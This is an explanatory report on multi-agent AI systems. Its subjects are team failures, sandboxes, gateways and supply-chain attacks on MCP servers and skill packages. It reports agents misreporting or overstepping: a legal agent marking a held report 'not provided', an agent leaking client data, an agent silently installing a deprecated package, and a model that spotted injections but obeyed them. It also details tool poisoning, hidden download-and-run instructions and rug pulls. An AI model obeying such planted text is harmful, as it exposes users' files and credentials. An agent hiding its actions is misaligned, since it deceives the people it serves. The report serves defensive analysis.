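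The 14 types fall into three groups: problems of system design, such as unclear instructions and roles; misalignment between agents, such as failures to share or use information; and verification problems, such as accepting a result without checking it properly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives each group's share of failures in an earlier version with about 200 runs: 41.8% for design, 36.9% for misalignment and 21.3% for verification. On these figures, a final checker would directly address only about a fifth of the failures, although a good one might catch some of the others.

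Cemri and Pan argued that better models alone wouldn't solve these problems, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. Their failure rates come from systems from 2025 and earlier and don't describe current ones. The rates also don't show that single agents would have done better on the same tasks.

The argument about organisation has held up better than the failure rates. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 488 scenarios where agents worked for different people or companies. Each agent had private files and credentials, and none could finish the job alone. The researchers identified 20 types of failure. Agents often ignored the directory of other agents unless the task named the documents that someone else held. One legal agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" when an agent it had never contacted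 had the file. Lead agents also submitted work before others had replied, more often in larger teams.

The runs were meant to diagnose problems, so they don't measure how often each would occur in ordinary business. They do show a flaw in the usual way of scoring teams, since a team could get full marks for its final document even though one agent had leaked its client's confidential data. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent by how well it served the party it represented.

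MAST also misses many faults outside the conversation between agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures developers reported on GitHub, including problems with building, connecting and maintaining agent systems. About 63% of these failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST made finer distinctions about coordination. MAST may therefore be of little help to an importer whose agents stop working after a software update.

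### When a team beats a single agent

The most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a group mainly at Google. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The four team designs were independent agents whose answers a program joined together, agents directed by a central orchestrator, peers that debated, and a hybrid of the last two.

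| Task set | Single agent's success | Change with a team, depending on design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| System administration | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%. These percentages are relative, so the 80.8% gain, in financial analysis, was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

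The run records help explain the difference. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made an object in three short steps, each depending on the one before. The team of agents assigned one member to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both facts were readily available, and used its budget on messages.

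Coordination used a lot of that budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a team with an orchestrator and 44.3 for a hybrid team. Single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as teams with an orchestrator. However, teams with an orchestrator failed to use information already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Errors from rounding and converting units fell slightly with an orchestrator, to 18.3%, but rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams, where more messages gave them more chances to spread.

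Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors caused during a run. But final failure rates differed far less, at 63.0% of tasks for independent teams and 53.4% for single agents.

They also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The effect behind this threshold was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The threshold still predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark, so it is a useful rule of thumb. Office tasks are an exception, as single agents solved 62.9% of them but debating peers did slightly better.

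The fixed budget also matters. It averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so adding agents left fewer tokens for each. Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. A company willing to pay for more tokens might not face this limit. In Kim and colleagues' tests of team size, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied the number of agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams, while total use kept rising as the team grew. The team size with the fewest tokens per agent may not build the best application. The study attributes effective growth partly to how the agents' interactions are organised, so a different division of labour could support a larger team.

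For the importer, agents can get the freight quote and the exchange rate while they classify the helmets. The classification and the duty lookup depend on each other, so one agent should probably do both. Splitting them would add a handover without saving time.

Another reason to use several agents is that they may have access to different resources. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, because all their agents had access to the same tools. The customs broker may have records, expertise or filing rights that the importer cannot get, however many tokens it uses. The importer then has to delegate, even if coordination makes the job slower and less reliable than it would be with a single agent that had the same access.

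### Paying for a handover

The core A2A protocol has no payment method. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, also note that it has no escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is done, and no way to resolve disputes. Separate protocols provide some of these functions.

x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, attaches a payment to a web request. It uses the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". When the importer's agent asks for a duty rate, the server replies with this code, a price and payment details. The agent signs a payment, typically in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks it and returns the rate. This suits calls that cost a fraction of a cent, for which opening an account would be too much trouble.

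The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets users authorize agents to spend money. The user signs a mandate that records what the agent may buy and on what terms. A seller can check the mandate before accepting an order, and a bank can consult it if the user later denies having approved the purchase. AP2 can work with cards and digital currencies, and an agent could use an AP2 mandate to show that the user authorized a payment it makes through x402.

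Neither protocol establishes that the duty rate was correct. Ruan and Zhang propose a blockchain system that would hold payments in escrow and could cancel a whole chain of purchases if one step failed. The importer would then not have to pay for a freight quote made useless by a failed duty calculation. They have tested some components in a prototype, but no deployment exists, and they leave disputes about the quality of a result to future work. If a connection breaks after the importer's agent has paid for a call, the agent needs proof of that payment to retry without paying again.

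## Where borrowed tools run

Every call in the import job runs somebody's code on some computer. The harm this code can do depends on which computer runs it and which files, keys and networks it can reach from there.

### Remote, local and self-written code

When the importer's agent calls a remote server or delegates to the broker's agent, the code runs on the provider's machine. That code receives only what the agent sends, such as a tariff code or the whole order, and can't open other files on the importer's computer. But the importer can't see how the provider protects that data. If the agent also sends a token for an account, a flaw in the provider's system can expose the account.

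*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on the German web host Mittwald, which ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. The attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. A sandbox on a customer's machine would not have helped, because the attacker took the tokens from Mittwald's systems.

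A local MCP server is a program that the agent's application starts on the user's machine, normally with the user's permissions. The importer may want only a duty rate from it, but the program can open any file the importer can, including invoices and saved keys. Command-line tools add to this risk because, according to Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026), they usually keep their login in a file on disk, where another local program may be able to read it.

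The third case is code that the agent writes and runs itself. Someone can review a borrowed program once and keep using that version, but the agent's own code is new each time. The agent may delete the wrong folder or follow instructions planted by a prompt injection. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, therefore treats the agent as an adversary with full control inside the sandbox, whatever made it misbehave. Scripts in skill packages combine both problems, since a stranger writes them and the agent decides when to run them.

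### Malware that ran before the first tool call

On 26 November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub that posed as helpers for customers of the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) explains that a user had to copy one of the servers from GitHub and point an agent at it. When the agent started the server on a Windows machine, it ran malware that stole data and replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900. Apiiro published no count of victims, and the sum may not equal their losses.

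In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent called any tool, so approval prompts for tool calls offered no protection. A model trained to resist prompt injections would not have helped either, because the attack used neither a planted instruction nor a flaw in the agent.

Other safeguards also failed or didn't apply. The attackers distributed the servers directly from GitHub, so the scanners that check software collections such as npm missed them. The projects looked popular, but 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them appeared to come from a batch of fakes. A project from the same operation came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), 36 of the operation's projects were live when Apiiro reported it, and GitHub had already removed 17.

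Protection in such a case depends on limiting what a program can reach from the moment it starts. If the agent's application had started the server in a sandbox with an empty folder, no clipboard access and a connection only to the exchange, the malware would probably have found little to steal. The application could also ask the user before starting a new server, but a user who has just chosen to install it will probably agree.

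Many users seem to have no such layer. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and a university course, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### What each kind of sandbox isolates

Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the program inside shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and network connections.

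| Sandbox | What it isolates | What it costs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system permissions | Files, addresses and functions that the rules forbid | Very little time, but someone must write good rules | Anything the rules allow, and attacks on the shared kernel |
| Container | The program's view of files, processes and networks | Preparing and starting a software image | Attacks on the shared kernel, and access to any folders or keys placed inside |
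| Small virtual machine | The whole program, with a kernel of its own | More memory and a longer start | Flaws in the software that runs the machine, shared folders and permitted connections |
| WebAssembly | A program that can use only the functions its host supplies | Adapting software to the format | Flaws in the runtime, and misuse of the supplied functions |

Operating-system permissions suit short scripts. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that aims to apply them in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. The tool also aims to show the user a program's file changes before keeping or discarding them. The paper argues that preparing a heavier sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, can be out of proportion to a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

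Containers are the most common choice for running agents' code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The system typically starts a fresh container, runs the code in it and then destroys it. But all containers on a computer share its kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel flaw can be enough to let code escape. An intermediate option, gVisor, puts a second kernel between the container and the computer's own, but this slows down programs that make many requests to the operating system.

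A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives each job its own stripped-down kernel. One hosted service starts one in under 200 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds each, starting a new machine for each of 1,000 short scripts would take 200 seconds in total, compared with 10 seconds at Sandlock's target. A provider could save time by keeping one machine running, but *Containing the Autonomous Operator* advises using a new sandbox for each session because a shared sandbox can carry data from one user to the next.

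WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program runs inside another program, the runtime, and cannot open a file or a network connection unless the runtime provides a function for it. This makes the format a good fit for a small duty calculator. It is less suitable for a script that depends on a lot of existing software, some of which may not run in WebAssembly.

None of these makes network access safe by itself. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the computer from the one between the sandbox and other machines. Suppose the importer puts the helmet order in a virtual machine with unrestricted internet access. The virtual machine protects the importer's other files, but the code inside can still send the order to anyone. To prevent this, the importer has to limit the addresses the sandbox can contact.

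Strong isolation can also fail. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) rates virtual machines above containers but calls them "not a panacea", and the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems had started inside a sandbox. More often, code can do harm without escaping. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that write code, and some did their damage entirely through actions the sandbox allowed. If a sandboxed script has permission to file customs declarations, for example, the sandbox will not stop it from filing a false one.

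### Using many tools through one program

Agents also run code in sandboxes to save tokens. With code execution, also called code mode, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and reads only what the program prints instead of every result. For an order with 20 products from China, the program could be:

```python
total = 0
for item in order:
    result = get_duty_rate(item["tariff_code"], "CN")
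    total += item["value"] * result["rate"] / 100
print(total)
```

Suppose the agent's tool definitions take up 8,000 tokens, and each call with its result takes up 300. If the model makes one call at a time, it runs 21 times and rereads the definitions and all earlier results each time. Leaving out the order itself, it reads

21 × 8,000 + 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 231,000 tokens.

With code execution, the model might load 1,000 tokens of definitions, write a 300-token program and receive a 100-token result. It reads the 1,000 tokens of definitions on its first run and all 1,400 tokens on its second. The total is 2,400 tokens, 99% fewer than without code execution.

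The saving from code execution depends heavily on what it is compared with. A model that requests all 20 rates at once also runs only twice, and reads 22,000 tokens. If it loads only the definitions it needs, it reads 8,000, and code execution then saves 70%. The saving in money may be smaller still, because providers often charge less for input they have recently processed.

The best-known figure for the tokens saved by calling tools from code comes from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025), which reports a 98.7% reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. This is for one illustrative example, in which an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer database. The baseline uses ordinary calls with all tool definitions loaded in advance, and the transcript passes through the model twice, when the agent reads it and when it writes it out again. Carey's *Code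 Mode* reports an even larger saving at the internet company Cloudflare, where two tools, one for search and one for running code, replaced definitions for more than 2,500 operations. The definitions shrank from 1.17 million tokens to about 1,000, but this doesn't count the tokens the agent uses to search for operations and write programs.

Later measurements cover whole tasks and show smaller savings. In April 2026 Anthropic reported savings of roughly 37% on complex, multi-step jobs. In Rai's simulated company with 42 tools, code execution used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary MCP calls. It also raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 85.7% to 99.2% and that of the weaker Nemotron-3-Nano from 36.1% to 55.5%, while Gemma-4-26B showed no clear change.

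Rai described the format of each tool's results in notes for the models. Without these notes, Gemma's success rate fell by 22.7 points and Nemotron's by 39.5. A model that calls tools one by one receives each result before it has to use it, but a model that writes the whole program in advance needs a description of the results to use the right field names, such as `rate`. MCP's optional output schema could supply this information, but Rai did not test it.

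Newer models seem to handle code execution better. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code as with ordinary calls. The other three were older GPT models that wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their programs crashed. Code had its largest advantage, 18.8 points, on chains of at least 12 calls. The test's tools recorded their inputs but returned no real results, so the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves. The test shows that models can write correct calls, but it is weaker evidence of how they cope with unexpected data.

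In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the built-in tools of two coding agents with a single tool for running code. This setup cost between 24.6% less and 14.4% more than the cheapest alternative, depending on the agent and the kind of task, although the increase was not statistically significant. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points. The agents already had efficient tools for reading and editing files, so code execution had less room to improve on them.

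### What disappears from the conversation

Code execution saves tokens by keeping intermediate results out of the conversation, but those results are also a record of the work. Suppose the duty service again returns 0.04 instead of 4, this time for all 20 products. With ordinary calls, the model or a person reading along would have 20 chances to notice the odd rates, whereas code execution would show them only the total.

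The program can hide actions in the same way. If it files 20 customs declarations, the importer's application handles only one request to run code, and a person who approves that request has in effect approved all 20. Cloudflare warns in *Build a Code Mode MCP server* that its software does not provide lasting approval for each call inside the program. It tells developers to check permissions in the tools themselves, before a call changes anything.

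With code execution, the agent also has fewer chances to change course. Felendler and colleagues compared code execution with step-by-step tool calls on tasks from ten MCP servers, using three older GPT models. Code execution needed fewer tokens, fewer turns and less time, usually with similar quality. But it did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, for instance because the program lacked a branch for a case that came up. Agents that worked step by step could sometimes recover from such mistakes. Felendler and colleagues also point out that separate steps give a person time to intervene between failed attempts.

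Keeping data out of the conversation has advantages too. An agent can move customers' addresses from one system to another without the model reading them. Few people would read 20 intermediate results anyway, whereas a person can inspect a program before it runs. But a correct program can still process false data, as in the duty example. The software around the sandbox can record each call and its result without sending them to the model. This keeps most of the token savings, but somebody has to check the records.

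### Gateways between agents and tools

A gateway is a service that handles every call between agents and tools. In a larger importing company, a call could pass through the gateway as follows.

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway and identifies itself.
2. The gateway applies the company's rules, for instance by asking a person before it allows `file_declaration`.
3. It adds the key for the customs-data service, which the agent never sees.
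4. It forwards the call, records the result and returns it to the agent.

The company can then change a rule or replace a key in one place instead of on every employee's computer. Carey describes Cloudflare portals that put several MCP servers behind one gateway with a shared login. The July 2026 revision of MCP also makes gateways easier to build. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that each web request in the release candidate names the operation and the tool in its headers, so a gateway can direct the request without reading its body. If a gateway also bases permissions on these headers, something must check that the body names the same tool.

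Code execution can make a gateway's rules less useful. If the provider runs the agent's program on its own server, the gateway receives only a call to a tool named `execute`, whether the program looks up a rate or files a declaration. The gateway can apply separate rules to these actions only if the program runs on the company's side and its calls pass through the gateway.

A gateway also controls only the traffic that reaches it. The fake crypto servers did their damage without an MCP call, so a gateway for tool calls would not have stopped them. The sandbox has to block the other routes. Cloudflare's sandbox blocks direct outgoing connections by default, so the program can reach other systems only through the tools or a function that the host provides. The host adds the credentials outside the sandbox, where the program cannot read them.

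Concentrating access in this way creates a single point of failure. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is still unavailable for almost nine hours a year, during which the agents lose all their tools. A break-in is worse, because the gateway may hold keys to every service the company uses. LiteLLM is a gateway that many applications use to reach language models. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used a leaked master key to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software release, which stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

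For a company with hundreds of agents, a well-guarded gateway is probably still safer than copies of the same keys on hundreds of computers. The company can limit the damage from a break-in by using keys that expire quickly and having no master key. It also has to revoke a leaked key promptly, which nobody had done in the LiteLLM case.

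## Attacks through listings, descriptions and updates

Sandboxes and gateways limit what a hostile capability can do once it runs, but an attacker first has to get an agent to choose it. The attacker can imitate a trusted listing, hide instructions in a description, change the content after review, or take over something its owner has abandoned. Much of the evidence on real cases comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, so it matters how they obtained their numbers.

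### Imitation at listing

The simplest attack is to copy something the user already trusts. Ghumare describes fake Agent Cards that are identical to a trusted card except for the endpoint address. If the importer's agent finds such a copy of the customs broker's card in a registry, it sends its order to the attacker. A signature does not prevent this unless the agent also checks who owns the signing key.

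Publisher names can mislead in the same way. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker created the GitHub organisation `getpaperclipai` in July 2026 to imitate `paperclipai`, which makes the AI tool Paperclip. A registry that checks who owns a name would correctly confirm that the attacker owned `getpaperclipai`. Registries could hold back new names that closely resemble established ones, but this would also delay honest developers who publish their own versions of a project. Zenity also found hundreds of reserved, empty package names that it believes are meant for later attacks, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

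Popularity is weak evidence of authenticity, because an attacker can fake it, as in the Apiiro case, or borrow it from a well-known collection.

### Instructions hidden in descriptions

Exaggerated praise in a tool's description makes agents choose the tool more often. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the description to try to make the agent do something its user never asked for, such as sending the attacker a private file. The agent may follow these instructions without calling the poisoned tool. Attackers can also hide instructions in the descriptions of input fields, in a tool's results, or in the example requests on an Agent Card.

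In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 45 such attacks on 18 models. They ran each model through 11 agent frameworks and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. The agent received a harmless request and had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker, such as reading the secret, or if the attacker's test server received a request.

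The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict. The test server received a request in about 8% of runs and the secret itself in 2.8%. These two figures may understate the danger, because many of the other successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had programmed only to record the call.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
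| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit in an earlier benchmark, MCPTox. The newest Claude models in the table break that pattern, but newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2, which failed in 21.6% of runs. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

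The low rates may not hold against new attacks. The scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training, and the researchers did not adapt their attacks to each model.

The choice of framework usually mattered much less than the choice of model. None of the frameworks checked the content of descriptions, and nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that reused a legitimate tool's name. An attacker could avoid this check by choosing another name. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, had the highest rate, at 34.4%. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to code. If they are right, agents that use code execution to save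 tokens may need extra protection.

They also built a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length in descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. Those 125 came from ten servers, so a company would get almost one false alarm per server. Most false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, as harmless descriptions often do. The scanner missed attacks that arrived in tool results and many worded as ordinary policy.

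It is also unclear who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that the application should review tool calls. LangChain, a framework, said its library was meant to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said their software treats configured servers as trusted. This trust is reasonable for a company's own servers but not for a stranger's server that an agent found in a registry.

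### Content that changes after review

On 22 June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill package called `brand-landingpage`, whose stated purpose was to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection that had 156 packages and about 36,000 stars. The collection accepted it after a few days, so the package could benefit from the collection's popularity. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

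The package contained no malicious code. It included instructions for the agent to follow the setup documentation at a linked address, which belonged to AIR, not Google. At first the link led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the package as safe. After people had installed the package, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

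AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached, and reported about 26,000. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the number, and AIR also used the report to promote its new marketplace for skill packages. The method is better supported, because three weeks earlier the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed Cisco's scanner, the three scanners used by the directory skills.sh, and the detector at ClawHub, the directory for the OpenClaw agent.

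In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the package through GitHub and found it still in the collection on 23 September. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written every instruction in it. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know Google's real address to notice.

In the Paperclip attack, the attacker changed the package itself. Zenity reconstructed the events from archived pages and the project's history on GitHub.

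| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies the whole Paperclip project |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows installations of the copied skill packages, which are still harmless |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide, and the packages reach eighth place on the site's trending list |
| 1 August | Zenity finds the packages while testing a large batch for a conference talk |
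| 2 August | The owners of skills.sh and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The guide told agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and other credentials, then sent what it found to the attacker. The main instruction files still described ordinary tasks. Agents opened the guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, so someone who read only the main files would have missed the attack.

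The packages had more than 1.7 million installations in total, a figure Zenity Labs took from the public counters on skills.sh. These counters do not count unique users, and some of the installations date from before the packages became malicious, so the number of victims is unknown.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the skill packages remained malicious and available for 22 days. This is a single case, but it suggests that monitoring is much weaker for skill directories than for older software collections.

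An MCP server's provider can likewise rewrite a tool's definition after a user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) noted in April that MCP had no way to pin a description to a version. A client can instead store a hash of each definition and ask for approval again if the hash changes. None of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study did this.

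A hash of the definition doesn't cover the code on a remote server. A duty service could start selling copies of the importer's orders to a competitor without changing its description. Reviewing the provider's public code may not help, because the server can run something different.

### Abandoned servers

In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a researcher at the security firm OX describes the firm's study of 15,465 MCP server listings from five registries. The listings contained 5,095 unique hostnames, of which 2.3%, about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests, possibly containing users' data, from every agent still configured to use the old server.

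These figures describe weaknesses rather than attacks, since the article does not report that anyone had taken over the six domains. According to the article, 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, which may matter for a company's data rules but is not a security fault. The official MCP Registry checks ownership and keeps a denylist, so OX's conclusion that MCP marketplaces have no review at all would be too strong for it, although the registry could still miss a lapsed domain.

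Agents can also install abandoned software without looking in any registry. The security company Glow examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one whose owner advises against using it. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that in 98% of these sessions the agent appeared to have taken the name from its model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old server. In one example, an agent was asked for a GitHub server and installed an archived one from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own.

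The 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers, because Glow looked only at sessions where an agent had chosen one. Glow also counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of deprecated servers since July 2025, but that total doesn't separate downloads by agents from those by people and other software.

Glow found four serious flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that controls a web browser, and it allows a prompt injection to make the agent run any command on the user's machine. Nobody had seen attackers use it, but the maintainers said the project was archived in May 2025 and would not receive a fix.

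Warnings may not solve the problem. In one session, the agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. The software that runs the agent could block deprecated packages, but this would protect only the users of products that do it. New models could learn the current names, but both old and new models would retain other names that have since gone out of date.

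### The chance of installing something malicious

Suppose 1% of listings are malicious, and a company installs 50 packages that it chooses independently and at random. If *p* is the malicious share and *n* the number of installations, the chance of getting at least one malicious package is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If the company installs only from a curated list on which 0.1% of packages are malicious, the chance falls to 4.9%. A curator can therefore be useful without catching every malicious package, but has to remove malicious packages at a much higher rate than harmless ones.

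Automated scanners don't reliably detect malicious packages. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skill packages. It also introduced a system that runs each package in a sandbox, blocks dangerous actions and has a language model assess the evidence. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined packages from many sources and tested scanners on sources that had been held back. It also trained a simple classifier that judges packages by the words they contain. The last column below applies the measured rates to a directory where 1% of packages are malicious, and assumes that the company installs 50 of the packages that pass.

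| Scanner and test | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged | Chance of at least one malicious package in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | – | – | 39% |
| Cisco, default settings (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 91% | 55% | 9% |
| System with sandbox runs (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| Cisco, serious alerts only (Wang and colleagues) | 2.5% | 1.1% | 39% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, without a language model (Wang and colleagues) | 0% | 0.55% | 40% |
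| SkillFortify (Wang and colleagues) | 25.3% | 49.9% | 53% |
| Word-based classifier (Wang and colleagues) | 95.6% | 62.4% | 6% |

SkillFortify would make the company's choices riskier, because it rejected harmless packages at about twice the rate of malicious ones. The classifier gives the lowest risk but rejects most of the useful packages. Truong-Le and colleagues' system best balances low risk against keeping useful packages, although 60 harmless packages are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

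Cisco's scanner had very different results in the two tests, which used different packages. Wang and colleagues also counted only the scanner's more serious alerts and gave it only each package's main instructions. A company therefore can't rely on a published detection rate without checking that the test's settings and packages resemble its own.

Using several scanners would probably catch more risks. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scanners' public reports on nearly 400 packages and sorted the findings by how each risk works. In 79.9% of cases where a kind of risk was reported in a package, only one scanner had reported it. But the comparison didn't establish which findings were correct, so some of the extra warnings may be false alarms.

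The true share could also be far from the assumed 1%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that a search of 134,934 packages in three marketplaces found 82 with hidden malicious content, or 0.06%. The detector was set to avoid false alarms, so it probably missed some. At that share, 50 independent installations would have a 3% chance of including a malicious package. Truong-Le and colleagues' system would also flag about 160 harmless packages for every malicious one, more than most reviewers would tolerate. At the other extreme, the security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw packages it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of another security company, Palo Alto Networks. At that share, 50 random installations would almost certainly include a malicious package.

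Real choices are not independent either. People and agents favour packages that rank highly, and attackers try to push malicious ones up the rankings. If malicious packages make up 1% of listings but 3% of installations, the chance that at least one of 50 installations is malicious rises from 39% to 78%.

Malicious packages also come in groups. OpenSourceMalware found 386 that attackers had published on ClawHub within three days, all connected to the same control server. Suppose a company takes ten packages from each of five publishers, and 1% of publishers are malicious. Its chance of getting any malicious package is only 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%, but if one of its publishers is malicious, all ten of that publisher's packages are too. The expected number of malicious packages is the same as before, 0.5.

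Agents that use the same model at different companies may also choose the same deprecated server from memory, so one flaw can expose all of those companies.

### Which defences would have worked

The main defences work at different points, so each would have stopped some of these attacks and missed others.

| Defence | AIR's package | Paperclip copies | Expired domains | Deprecated servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
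| Pinned version and hash | No, because only the linked page changed | Yes, for users who pinned a harmless version | No, because the address stays the same | No, because the old flaws remain |
| Review of everything fetched at run time | Yes, if the reviewer questioned the script | Yes, if the reviewer questioned the download | Only if the new owner's replies looked suspicious | Not the installation, but perhaps a later prompt injection |
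| Rescanning | Only if the scanner followed the link again | Yes, from the first scan that detected the guide | Yes, if the scan included domain registrations | Yes, if the software acted on the result |
| Revocation | Only after someone discovered the attack | From 2 August, for new installations | Only if clients also removed the address | Yes, if it blocked installation |
| Delay before updates | No, because the package had no update | Yes, if longer than 22 days | No | No |
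| Curated list | Only if the curators checked who owned the link | Yes, if it listed only the real publisher | Yes, if the curators removed dead servers | Yes, if the agent couldn't install anything else |

Pinning protects against a malicious update but also keeps out security fixes. A company that pins the duty service's version has to review new versions regularly, or it may end up running one that is no longer maintained. It can also save a reviewed copy of any linked documentation and have the agent read that instead of the live page.

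Reviewing everything an agent fetches is the most general defence, but it takes a lot of work. A person can't read every page, and a model that does the reading may itself follow a prompt injection. The company can reduce the work by blocking downloads of executable code unless someone approves them. A sandbox that restricts network access also helps, though an administrator might have approved AIR's address because it looked like part of Google's product.

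A delay helps only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait. One day would have been enough for the attacker's PyPI packages, but a week would have been too short for the skill packages. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and an attacker may try to pass off a malicious update as an urgent fix.

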